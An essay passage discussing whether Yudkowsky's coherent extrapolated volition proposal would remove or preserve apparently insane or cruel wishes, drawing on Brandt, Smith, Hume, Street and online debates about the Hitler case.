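# Would coherent extrapolated volition filter out a person's insanity or preserve it?

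## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and what "insanity" can mean in it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what goal programmers should give a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, put it forward in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought programmers shouldn't write their own moral principles into the AI, because they might have the principles wrong. He thought it no better to have the AI do whatever people ask, because people ask for things they later regret. Under CEV, the AI would instead work out what people would want if they were better informed, more thoughtful and closer to their own ideals, and act where those wishes agree.

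Wishes that look insane are a problem for the proposal. A person may hold such a wish only because of a mistake, in which case a process that corrects mistakes ought to remove it. But a person may also want something bizarre or horrible without having made any mistake. How CEV treats each wish depends on how the process works and on what "insane" means.

### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but does not help him, and Fred will predictably wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it.

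Fred's request for box A is his decision. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed, more thoughtful and more self-aware. The AI has to derive this from the person's own mind. For Fred, it would start with a model of his mind and estimate the effects of upgrades such as giving him new knowledge, a year to think, or another fifty years to grow up.

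Yudkowsky doesn't specify how the AI would do this. He calls the procedure "the dynamic" and says it takes in Fred's brain state, does "something complicated" and produces an answer. He also warns that the label proves nothing, since one could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Much of the disagreement about insanity comes from people making different assumptions about how the procedure works.

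The 2004 paper sets conditions on the extrapolation, four of which describe how the imagined person differs from the real one.

The simplest is that we "knew more". Fred learns where the diamond is and changes his request. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that he and others last revised in 2023, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it on learning what you know. In a harder version of the diamond story, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition on the problem is muddled, not that Fred "really" wants box B. This matters for anyone hoping that CEV will remove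 delusions, because a person with a delusion behaves rather like this second Fred.

"Thought faster" covers reasoning as opposed to information. For example, someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, with another week's thought, see a much simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking better. In the later article, he adds moral argument. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.

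The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" bears most directly on cruel wishes. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He would eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth of his people, but his wish to be free of hatred would keep growing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would reject the murder and be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

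The plan to kill Steve drops out because it conflicts with Fred's own ideals. The derivation doesn't rely on murder being wrong in general. (Yudkowsky says he would refuse to kill Steve regardless, but as a matter of his own ethics.) If Fred instead approved of his hatred on reflection, this clause would not remove the plan. The extrapolation also removes Fred's false belief in celestial beings but keeps the wish to stop hating that came with it. If a good wish can outlast a false belief in this way, a bad one presumably can too.

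The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People change by living among others, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to include that influence in its model, rather than extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He hoped in particular to capture the social forces that make people kinder, but allowed that the process might exclude some social influences as not worth including.

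In addition to meeting these four conditions, the AI should extrapolate as people wish it to. Before working out what Fred wants, it checks whether he wants a given desire to count, so he can disown a craving or a grudge. But the standard is still Fred's. When a correspondent suggested that a few wise people might have better goals than the rest, Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement of wisdom. It therefore has to start from the present self and extrapolate from there.

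### Muddle, spread and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, but he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolation, because the outcome depends on chance or on something too hard to compute. A 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow is spread. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

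The AI should give less weight to a result that scores badly on these measures, especially if the result tells it to do something rather than not to do something. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the muddle and spread grow too large, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

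He was much stricter about human helpers. He wrote that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision.

Muddle, spread and distance don't measure how strange or cruel a wish is. A man with a settled, predictable desire to hurt people, which he fully understands and would explain to anyone, has no muddle, no spread and almost no distance. A decent but confused person would have more of all three.

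### One person's volition and everyone's

The word "coherent" refers to agreement among many people, whereas the Fred example involves only one. After extrapolating each person's volition, the AI combines the results and acts only where they agree. In the later article, Yudkowsky supposes that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips (the stock example of what a machine with a pointless goal might do to us), while people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The strength and clarity of preferences also matter, along with the number of people who hold them. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky allows a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity to counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent, though the rules for combining volitions are disputed.

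So a wish can disappear either when a person's volition is extrapolated or when it is combined with other people's. Suppose that Fred learns everything relevant, thinks it through, examines his own hatred and still wants Steve dead. Extrapolation has preserved the wish. The AI then combines Fred's volition with those of Steve, Steve's family and several billion others who are against killing Steve, and Steve lives. The outcome is the same as if Fred had come to his senses, but his extrapolated volition still includes the wish, and an AI built to serve Fred alone would act on it.

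The essay *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues against having the AI extrapolate only one person's mind, because that person might be a psychopath, meaning someone whose values are markedly hostile to other people. More knowledge and better thinking might bring out the psychopath's more humane values, but this isn't guaranteed. Extrapolating a larger group reduces the risk. This seems right, but it only helps with values that are rare, and it gives no reason to think that extrapolation would make any one psychopath's values less hostile. A nasty preference that most people would keep on reflection would also survive when their values were combined.

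The two stages overlap a little. Growing up "together" brings other people's influence into each person's extrapolation, so Fred might lose a wish through that imagined influence before anyone outvotes him. A wish that is muddled after extrapolation also carries less weight when the wishes are combined. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation itself to produce much of the agreement, because many disagreements come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. But he insisted that the AI must not force agreement where there is none, and one possible result is that humanity does not want anything in this sense.

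### The argument about Hitler

Readers of the proposal argued about this question online, using Hitler as the test case. The discussion began with an AI that would only answer questions, and someone cited Hitler and Gandhi as two men who would never agree on what a more active AI should do. One commenter then remarked that an AI running on Hitler's extrapolated volition alone would still, depressingly, be preferable to the status quo.

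When asked to explain, the commenter said they had no great insight into Hitler's psychology, but thought CEV might filter out his insanity and produce mostly the same result as it would for anyone else. Even if it didn't, the commenter thought a universe of contented "Aryans" would be better than a dead one or one full of paperclips.

A critic replied that this was badly wrong, because CEV does not give people preferences that the rest of us consider sane, and people really do want drastically different things. The original commenter then qualified the claim, saying that CEV should produce saner-seeming preferences when apparent insanity comes from inconsistency or rests on false beliefs, but not when it merely uses those beliefs as a justification. The commenter declined to say whether Hitler was such a case. The critic still disagreed, and said the real error was the claim about getting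 the same result as for anyone else.

Another participant defended the suggestion by distinguishing what we consider to be Hitler's insanity from his actual insanity, since we may be largely insane ourselves. On this reading, CEV would remove whatever was really wrong with Hitler's thinking and whatever is really wrong with ours, and the results might be much the same. The participant rather expected that people would still differ afterwards, but did not think this was obvious. The critic replied with a hypothetical man whose extrapolated volition is a universe packed with stabbing victims. The critic said that assuming everyone converges in the end is a pleasant social habit, but a dangerous one when thinking about what such a machine would actually do.

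The two sides were partly talking past each other because several claims were in play at once. The claim that extrapolation removes a person's errors is close to true by definition, since that is most of what extrapolation is for. Whether what remains would look sane to the rest of us is a separate question, because our idea of sanity is not an input when the AI extrapolates someone else. The claim that what remains would be alike for everyone is stronger still. If "actual insanity" means anything within CEV, it has to mean whatever a person's own better-informed self would reject, so CEV would filter it out, but nobody in the exchange could say how much of Hitler would be removed with it.

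Another objection is that if Hitler's extrapolated volition came out the same as yours, your disagreement with him over whether to murder Jews has had no effect on the outcome, and that ought to worry you. One can reply that the disagreement might disappear the way a disagreement about the two boxes does, because one person was wrong about something and found out, but only if Hitler's hatred depended on an error.

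### Four kinds of apparent insanity

People in this debate used "insanity" to describe wishes that struck them as mad or monstrous, not as a diagnosis. Having a mental illness does not imply having strange values, let alone cruel ones, and a person in excellent mental health may want his neighbours dead. A wish can look insane for at least four reasons, and CEV treats them differently.

A wish that seems insane may rest on a false belief. A man drives forty minutes every Saturday to fill bottles at a spring because he is convinced that his tap water is full of lead. His neighbours think he is crazy. There is no lead, and if he came to believe that, he would stay at home. His preference is belief-dependent, meaning that he would lose it if he stopped holding some factual belief. Fred's preference for box A is the same kind. If the man accepted a test showing that the water was clean but kept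 driving, now for the taste, then his wish never depended on the belief, which was only a justification. It is not easy to tell these two cases apart from outside.

A person's insanity may rest on inconsistent preferences. Yudkowsky describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like this in ordinary people. No one would call them insane when they concern pizza, though someone who kept paying a small fee for every swap would start to seem odd. At least one of the preferences has to change, but the inconsistency does not determine which. Yudkowsky suggests giving the person the slice he would choose from all three at once, the one he would enjoy most, or the one he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. These methods may select different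 slices. He adds that the last answer might depend on how the problem is explained to the person, in which case another method should be used.

A wish may also be merely unusual and stable. A man might spend eleven years building a cathedral out of matchsticks, intending to burn it on the day he finishes. He knows how much work he will be destroying, has no false beliefs about matchsticks or cathedrals, and after much thought is glad to be the sort of person who does this. His preference is reflectively stable, meaning that he would keep it after full information and consistent reasoning, so CEV's clauses would not change it. He is harmless, unlike the man with the stabbing victims, but that is a difference in what they want, and the clauses only deal with how a person comes to want it. An invented example cannot show that any real person is like the stabber, but it does show that extrapolation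 alone would not stop such a person if he existed.

The remaining wishes are harder to classify because they mix belief and value so closely that nobody can separate them. For example, a jealous husband is sure that his wife is deceiving him and wants to read all her messages. His jealousy makes him treat a late train as evidence, and the evidence he gathers keeps him jealous. If someone corrected his belief about the train, he would find other evidence, but if he became less jealous, he might drop the belief without learning anything new. Anyone asking what he would want if he knew the facts has to decide how jealous he remains while he learns them, and the instruction to imagine that he "knew more" doesn't specify this. Hitler's antisemitism seems to be the same kind of mixture on a vast scale. It combined false claims about what Jews were doing with a contempt for them that made the claims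 easy to believe, so one reader could see an error that knowledge would remove and another could see a value that would survive it.

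## The view that reflection removes insanity because it removes error

The most hopeful answer to the question about Hitler is that very few people have insane values. On this view, most people who want terrible things have fairly ordinary values but are badly mistaken about the facts, other people or themselves. An AI that extrapolates their volitions would remove the insane wishes by correcting these mistakes, so it would need no test for sanity.

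This view holds only if a person's terrible wishes depend on their mistakes. Some of its defenders also believe that everyone would end up wanting the same things, which is harder to support.

### Why more knowledge might bring people together

Yudkowsky expected much of the agreement to come simply from people knowing more and thinking faster. Suppose two sisters inherit a house. One wants to sell it because she thinks the roof is rotten, and the other wants to keep it because a cousin told her the roof would last thirty years. Neither wants to lose money. A surveyor could settle their disagreement by inspecting the roof.

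But if one sister wants the house mainly so that the other can't have it, the surveyor's report won't help. More knowledge can even start a quarrel. The sisters may be content to divide the furniture until they learn that an ugly cabinet is worth more than the house. Knowledge helps people agree when they already want much the same thing, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often they do.

He also expected agreement because opposing hatreds cancel out when the AI combines people's wishes. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. This might stop hatred from affecting the outcome, but it wouldn't make anyone who hates saner. And if nearly everyone hated a small group, that group's own hatred might not be enough to cancel out everyone else's.

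Fred's plan to murder Steve is a better example of reflection changing what someone wants. Fred's error is unusual because it is about his own motive. He says that Steve hurts people, but he is driven by a hatred that he himself thinks can't justify killing. If he understood this, he could no longer defend the plan on his own terms. An AI that corrected only his beliefs about Steve would not change the plan if Steve does hurt people, and nothing in the story rules that out.

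Besides having Fred notice this, Yudkowsky has the AI reduce the imagined Fred's hatred. It's not obvious that making someone less hateful counts as correcting an error. He suspects that it would seem more natural if people could routinely alter their own minds, and that we would then treat Fred's regret after reducing his hatred much like his regret after learning that the diamond was in the other box.

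This has some merit, but the diamond is in box B whatever Fred thinks, whereas his hatred counts as a fault only because he disapproves of it. Fred's story gives no reason to think that everyone who hates would disapprove of their own hatred.

Yudkowsky responded to readers who thought most people were too rotten for CEV to work by asking what they were comparing people with. Someone who imagines humanity's wishes coming true and recoils must be judging the result by a standard that came from a human brain. CEV is meant to extrapolate the part of a person that recoils, not the part that imagined the bad outcome. This explains how someone full of nasty impulses could still have a decent extrapolated volition, but it doesn't show that the people those readers considered rotten would recoil too.

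Yudkowsky admitted that he had not shown this. He thought it unlikely that most of humanity has no wish to be better, but called this intuition worthless as reasoning. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and that might be enough to account for all the famous examples of kindness. The other 80 per cent would be selfish enough not to vote themselves into hell, but they might approve a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, which would not harm any of the voters. He called this a real possibility under CEV as he then understood it.

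### People who avoid reflection and people who reason badly

In an online argument in February 2010, a critic said that for CEV to succeed, its designers would need, among other things, a way to decide whose volitions to include, so that superstitious, vengeful or demented people didn't condemn everyone else to a perfect and endless hell. A defender of the hopeful view answered that the AI needed a way of interpreting volition that "washes out superstition and dementation", rather than a way of excluding people. The critic replied that it made more sense to leave such people out, just as someone who wants a clean shirt keeps a dirty nappy out of the machine instead of looking for a better detergent.

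The critic also asked how learning facts would stop anyone wanting revenge. One participant answered that people who understand where the desire comes from seem to feel it less. Revenge makes strategic sense because people are less likely to attack someone who is known to retaliate, and a person who learns this can see that he has a choice about whether to keep the desire. The participant didn't know how many people would choose to give it up. The participant was also unsure whether CEV should imagine people with plenty of time to think, since this favours what they want when calm over what they want when angry. Perhaps, the participant suggested, there ought to be a negotiated compromise between the two instead.

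Another participant imagined wanting to hurt a man who had killed a loved one but could never kill again. In this example, thinking clearly would show the participant that hurting him would only add needless suffering. But that assumes the point in dispute, because someone who wants revenge thinks the suffering is deserved, not needless.

A better argument is that what it feels like to be hurt is itself a fact, and most people who hurt others know it poorly. A man who hates Jews because he believes they killed Christ might change his mind on learning that Christianity is false, if it is. He might also change it on learning what it is like to be a Jew in a pogrom, attacked for something that happened centuries before he was born. "Knew more" could include that experience, which would plausibly change many people. It would do less to change a sadist, who may understand his victim's pain well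 and want it for that reason.

One defender divided evil people into three groups. Some could reflect seriously on what they are doing but avoid it, perhaps because they are too absorbed in hating someone. Others reflect but make mistakes. The rest reflect properly and still end up with values that conflict badly with ours. The defender called this last group "Lovecraftian", after the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and thought the critic was too quick to assume that people belonged to it.

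If the defender is right, CEV has a good answer to most evil, because the AI can do the thinking that some people avoid and correct the mistakes that others make. Only the Lovecraftians would keep their horrible wishes, and CEV would be in serious trouble only if they were a majority. Another participant added that most evildoers lead very ordinary lives, and doubted that their values in everyday matters differed much from anyone else's. That is probably true, but a man who loves his children and pays his debts can still have one monstrous wish, and that may be enough to do terrible harm.

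The division shows that the two sides disagree about how many people are Lovecraftian. It is very hard to tell which group someone belongs to, because a man consumed by hatred who refuses to think about it behaves the same way whether reflection would cure him or leave him hating more calmly. Nobody has seen anyone complete the kind of reflection that CEV imagines, so defenders have to rely on more ordinary changes of mind as evidence.

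### What people keep when they leave a religion

The defender's main evidence was that people who abandon a false belief system seldom seem to keep the values that went with it. The critic had pointed out that religions contain values as well as factual claims, including the widespread view that unbelievers ought to go to hell. Someone might lose the factual beliefs and keep that view. The defender asked how many atheists think that atheists, or even Christians, should burn in hell.

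Many people have left a religion, and very few of them still seem to want hell to exist. This suggests that even a wish that sounds monstrous can depend on a belief. A woman may approve of hell only because she thinks a just God created it, and stop approving when she stops believing in God.

However, the wish may disappear merely because someone who thinks that hell doesn't exist has little occasion to wish his neighbour there. The former believer may have given up only the expectation that sinners will suffer. A very powerful AI might be able to build a hell, and he has probably never had to say whether he would want that. Another defender thought it unlikely that people would keep this wish without the beliefs attached to it, but allowed that they might keep a general desire to punish anyone who breaks conservative social norms. A further participant accepted that some fundamentalists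 might become atheists who still want others to burn, however one extrapolated them, and proposed an additional test to exclude volitions that would not respect other people's volitions in return.

Someone else objected that political custom determines which beliefs and values go together. The commenter knew an agnostic woman who supported animal rights. A group that knew this sent her literature asking her to support abortion rights too, because people who hold one view often hold the other. She replied that being against torturing animals didn't mean she was in favour of killing babies. The commenter argued that these views have no logical connection, so a person without the usual political influences might combine them differently.

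The same may be true of people who leave a religion. A man may start spending time with people who are mostly atheists and mostly against eternal punishment, and pick up both attitudes from them rather than reason his way from atheism to mercy. If CEV removed the influence of political custom, he might lose his religion and keep values that the rest of us dislike.

I doubt this defeats the argument, because CEV doesn't remove all social influence. The AI has to model people growing up together, so the model might include the new friends who made the former believer kinder. But then he would have become kinder because of those friends, and the evidence was supposed to show that correcting his beliefs was enough.

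People who have always found hell disgusting have more reason to leave a religion that teaches it than people who rather enjoy the idea. Former believers may therefore include many who never wanted anyone to burn. If so, their present views are weak evidence of how losing their faith would change people who do want that. Measuring people's views before and after they leave would give better evidence than impressions of atheists one has met.

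People who expect reflection to remove error also tend to expect it to remove other people's errors, so opposing sides could accept the same procedure while expecting opposite results. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building an AI who are cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They might agree to extrapolate everyone's volition, assuming that everyone would eventually see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't want them to discover in advance that we all end up as atheists, because they might interfere.

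### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Long before the argument about CEV, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to find out whether a desire would survive exposure to the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it requires neither a therapist nor an illness.

The procedure starts with a desire, and Brandt was mainly interested in things people want for their own sake. A single fact is enough to correct Fred's request for box A, because he only wants the box for the diamond. It's less obvious how facts could change his desire for diamonds.

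The next step is to gather the relevant information, which is any information that would make the desire stronger or weaker if the person thought about it. Brandt limited the information to what the evidence and logic available at the time would support, so the person doesn't have to know everything.

The person then thinks about this information repeatedly and as vividly as possible, at times when it could affect the desire. Hearing a fact once may not change the desire. For example, most smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but few regularly picture themselves struggling to breathe. Nobody may use rewards, punishments, prestige or emotionally loaded language to influence the person, because Brandt wanted any change to come from the information alone.

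Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives the process, or if it is a new desire that the process would produce, and as irrational if it disappears.

Brandt required repetition because he relied on psychological theories of conditioning to explain desires. In these theories, people come to like or dislike something by associating it with other experiences. A boy bitten by a neighbour's dog may grow up disliking all dogs. As an adult, he knows that most dogs are friendly, but knowing this does little to change how he feels. If he repeatedly pictured friendly dogs in enough detail, the old association should weaken.

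He thought that many desires had faults of this kind. People generalise from one untypical experience, or want something because their parents and neighbours taught them to, without having experienced it themselves. They may also want something far too much because they were deprived of it as children. Other desires depend more directly on false beliefs.

On Brandt's theory, reflection can change feelings that no single belief supports, which gives the hopeful view a better account of how reflection might remove hatred. Suppose a man learned from his father to despise a group of people he has never met. Correcting the false stories he tells about them might not help, because he could always find new ones. But if he repeatedly imagined their actual lives, his contempt might fade until he no longer wanted the stories to be true.

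But Brandt admitted that some odd desires would survive. A person may have acquired a desire so early and so firmly that no amount of vivid information would remove it. Under Brandt's definition, that desire is not irrational, however strange it looks or badly it was acquired. To make an exception for such desires, he would have needed another standard for condemning them, and he wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic.

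The procedure could also remove desires that seem sensible. A man who kept vividly picturing the contents of the other guests' stomachs might stop enjoying dinner parties. The images would be accurate and would change what he wanted, but it's hard to say what mistake they would correct. Brandt could reply that the man must also picture the food and the conversation, which might restore his enjoyment. But that would depend on which images affected him more, which seems to have little to do with error.

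CEV gives more weight than Brandt does to what people think of their own desires. Suppose Fred wishes he didn't hate anyone, but still hates Steve after going through cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt would have to accept the hatred as rational, whereas CEV could still discount it because of Fred's wish.

### Smith's claim that rational people would agree

Brandt didn't claim that everyone would end up with the same desires. The philosopher Michael Smith went further, arguing in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that if there are any reasons for action in the ordinary sense, fully rational people would all agree about what to do in a given situation. If he is right that such reasons exist, a murderous wish could survive one person's ideal reflection only if it would survive everyone's.

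Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates well. Part of deliberating well is making one's desires more coherent and unified. For example, a woman might care about her family, her friends and any stranger she meets, but not about strangers in other countries. If she can't find a difference that justifies this, she may begin to care about them too. She would then have a new basic desire, not just a better way of getting what she already wanted. Reasoning can therefore change people's aims more on Smith's account than facts can on Brandt's.

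Smith defends convergence partly by considering how people talk about reasons. If you say there is a reason to save a drowning man and I say there isn't, we seem to contradict each other. But if you only meant that you would want to save him after ideal reflection, and I meant that I wouldn't, we could both be right. Smith concludes that when we discuss reasons, we assume fully rational people would agree. He also argues that reasons would be arbitrary if they depended on the desires each person happened to start with.

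This argument is about what we mean by "reasons", and our meaning could rest on a false assumption. People who argued about whether a neighbour was a witch also contradicted each other, but both sides wrongly assumed that witches existed. Smith accepts that if fully rational people wouldn't converge, there would be no reasons of the kind we talk about and no moral facts.

To support the assumption, Smith points to the history of moral argument. People once disagreed profoundly about slavery, for example, but came to agree. He thinks some remaining disagreements persist because people don't reason freely, as when they simply defer to religious authority. Yudkowsky was also impressed by moral change, and thought humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the past few thousand years. It chilled him to remember how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus.

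This history counts in favour of convergence, but it has the same weakness as the evidence about former believers. Wars, laws and economic changes helped to end slavery, so we can't tell how much of today's agreement came from better reasoning. Agreement about slavery also wouldn't show that people would agree about everything else. The history makes it more plausible that reflection would remove many cruel wishes than that it would remove all of them.

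Smith also considers a successful criminal who believes that he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people, and who has heard the arguments against this without being persuaded. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance, because nearly everyone else disagrees and he has no good grounds for trusting his own judgement over theirs. This criticism is fair if the criminal claims to know what every rational person would want, but not if he only predicts that he himself will still want the money after thinking about it. Sharon Street's ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined people with bizarre values but no false beliefs or inconsistencies, raise the same difficulty.

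Smith argues for convergence, but he doesn't derive it from his definition of a rational person. To do that, he would have to show that people with very different desires would reach the same result by making those desires more coherent. Coherence alone doesn't seem to guarantee this. The man who plans to burn his matchstick cathedral and someone who wants to preserve every cathedral ever built both have desires that fit together well.

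Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a moral argument so compelling that anyone who heard it with an open mind would have to accept it. If one exists, extrapolating people's volitions should find it. He planned for this possibility but said he didn't think it would happen, and CEV can work without convergence on this scale.

Another commenter asked why anyone who expected the same result from a chimpanzee, a murderer and Archimedes would extrapolate any of them instead of just printing the answer. One reply is that nobody knows the answer yet, and working it out may require a human mind, even if any human mind would work. But the chimpanzee's mind presumably wouldn't work. To include the murderer's, we need some evidence about murderers, such as whether they tend to be ashamed of their hatred or change their minds when they understand what they have done.

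## The view that reflection preserves coherent but strange ends

Many philosophers doubt that reasoning could produce the agreement Smith hoped for, because people can use it only to check whether their beliefs are true, their plans will work and their aims fit together. If these philosophers are right, extrapolation would remove strange wishes that depend on a mistake but keep the rest.

### Hume's test

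The best-known version of this view comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume, who used "passion" for any desire or emotion, thought that reason and passion could not oppose each other. He was disagreeing with moralists who liked to describe the two as rivals and to praise people who let reason win.

Hume argued that reason works out how ideas relate to each other, as in mathematics, and what causes what, and that neither gives anyone a motive. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the total wouldn't move him. Reason can't restrain a passion either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Hume also pointed out that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. He thought his anger couldn't be false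 because, like his thirst or his height, it doesn't represent anything.

Hume therefore thought a passion could be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like the fear of lead in clean tap water. Or the person may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that won't get him what he wants. Even then, Hume says, the judgement is at fault and not the passion. If neither applies, reason can't condemn the passion. A man who would let the whole world perish to save his finger from a scratch isn't unreasonable in Hume's sense, nor is one who would ruin himself to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

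Many wishes fail this test. Hume might want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and stop wanting it when you convince him that it doesn't. He thought passions always end this way as soon as we see our mistake, which is too optimistic if Brandt was right about how hard old associations are to break. But if an end rests on no belief at all, the test has no mistake to correct, even if an AI gives the imagined person every fact there is.

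Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve fits this view better than it first appears to. Hume would say that one of Fred's passions, the wish to be free of hatred, had outweighed another. If Fred had no such wish, reasoning alone couldn't give him one.

Hume also noticed that people mistake calm desires for reason, since neither causes any commotion they can feel. His examples of calm desires include both kindness to children and resentment. So if the AI gives an angry man an imagined year to think things over, the result may show only what he wants when calm, which may still be revenge.

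### The grass counter and other eccentrics

Later philosophers invented people who pass Hume's test and still seem to want the wrong things. Street's ideally coherent eccentrics must meet a higher standard than Hume's. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) illustrates the mistakes they must avoid with Laura, who orders bluefin tuna. She may not know that bluefin tuna are endangered. She may know this, and believe that nobody should eat endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she orders. Or she may never have considered the question, because her parents always ordered tuna, although she wants to be someone who does consider such questions. In each case Laura is wrong by her own standards, whereas an ideally coherent eccentric makes no such mistake and would choose the same thing after any amount of thought.

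In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a man who enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says that we would be surprised to meet him and would look for another explanation, perhaps that he counts grass to avoid dealing with people. But if he simply enjoys it, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that a good life for him would centre on counting grass.

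Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes a more disturbing case, in which a woman with anorexia would rather starve to death than give up her trim figure. She knows that she will die, and nothing else she values conflicts with her choice. Gibbard stipulates that she is coherent, though real patients may well not be.

The coherent Caligula, a character Hopster traces to a 1999 work, thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. He knows the relevant facts, has imagined living differently, and still approves of the torture on reflection. He is named after the Roman emperor, but the case doesn't depend on what the emperor was like.

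In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as much as anyone does, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that the days of the week are only a convention.

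### Street's defence of the man who ignores Tuesdays

Philosophers often use these characters to attack the view that a person's reasons depend on what that person values. On this view, the Tuesday man has good reason to choose the agonising operation. Parfit thought the preference irrational, and many readers agree, so the view seems to give the wrong answer. Street, who holds the view, replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

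She asks what happens to the man when Tuesday comes. Perhaps his feelings change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care what will happen to him the next day, but on Tuesday morning he is terrified and does everything he can to get out of the operation. In that case, the Monday man plots to make the Tuesday man suffer, and the Tuesday man tries to undo the plot. Something has certainly gone wrong, but it resembles a conflict between two people who share a body, and we might even feel that the Monday man is wronging somebody. The man is therefore a poor example of a single person whose values are strange but consistent.

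Suppose instead that he feels the same about Tuesdays on every day of the week, including Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy. During the operation, Indy notices the pain but doesn't mind it, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. On Wednesday he looks back on it without regret. His choice therefore seems quite sensible, and a friend who talked him into the Wednesday operation would be moving it to a day when the pain would upset him.

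Street argues that when we fully imagine someone who really is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, he no longer seems so obviously mistaken, and the case stops counting against the idea that his reasons depend on his own values. Anyone who hears only a sentence or two about the Tuesday man will probably imagine someone like themselves, who dreads pain whenever it comes and would be making a terrible mistake by disregarding it on Tuesdays.

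The Tuesday man seems a little less strange when compared with people who have common attitudes to time. Most people would rather their suffering were in the past than in the future, and want good experiences sooner rather than later. Common sense treats some of these attitudes as rational and others as not, but in *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) finds it surprisingly hard to explain why. If nobody can explain why it is acceptable to care less about past suffering, perhaps we should be less confident that the Tuesday man is mad to care less about what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

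More detail doesn't help with Caligula in the same way, because he becomes more alarming the more clearly we imagine him. According to Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street instead advises setting aside our intuitions about specifically moral reasons, because these may differ from the reasons a person has overall. It may be immoral for Caligula to torture people even though he has no reason to stop. In later work, Street added that Caligula's reasons for torturing people don't give anyone else a reason to help him. We can still condemn and stop him, because our reasons come from our own values.

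### Replies to Street

Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Indy isn't a real case of future Tuesday indifference. Suppose someone locks Indy in a dungeon where he can't keep track of the days. Eventually he will notice that he has stopped caring about his pain, and work out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference therefore comes from a change in how pain feels to him, and would be the same whatever the day was called. Since he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, he schedules pain for a time when it won't bother him, as anyone would.

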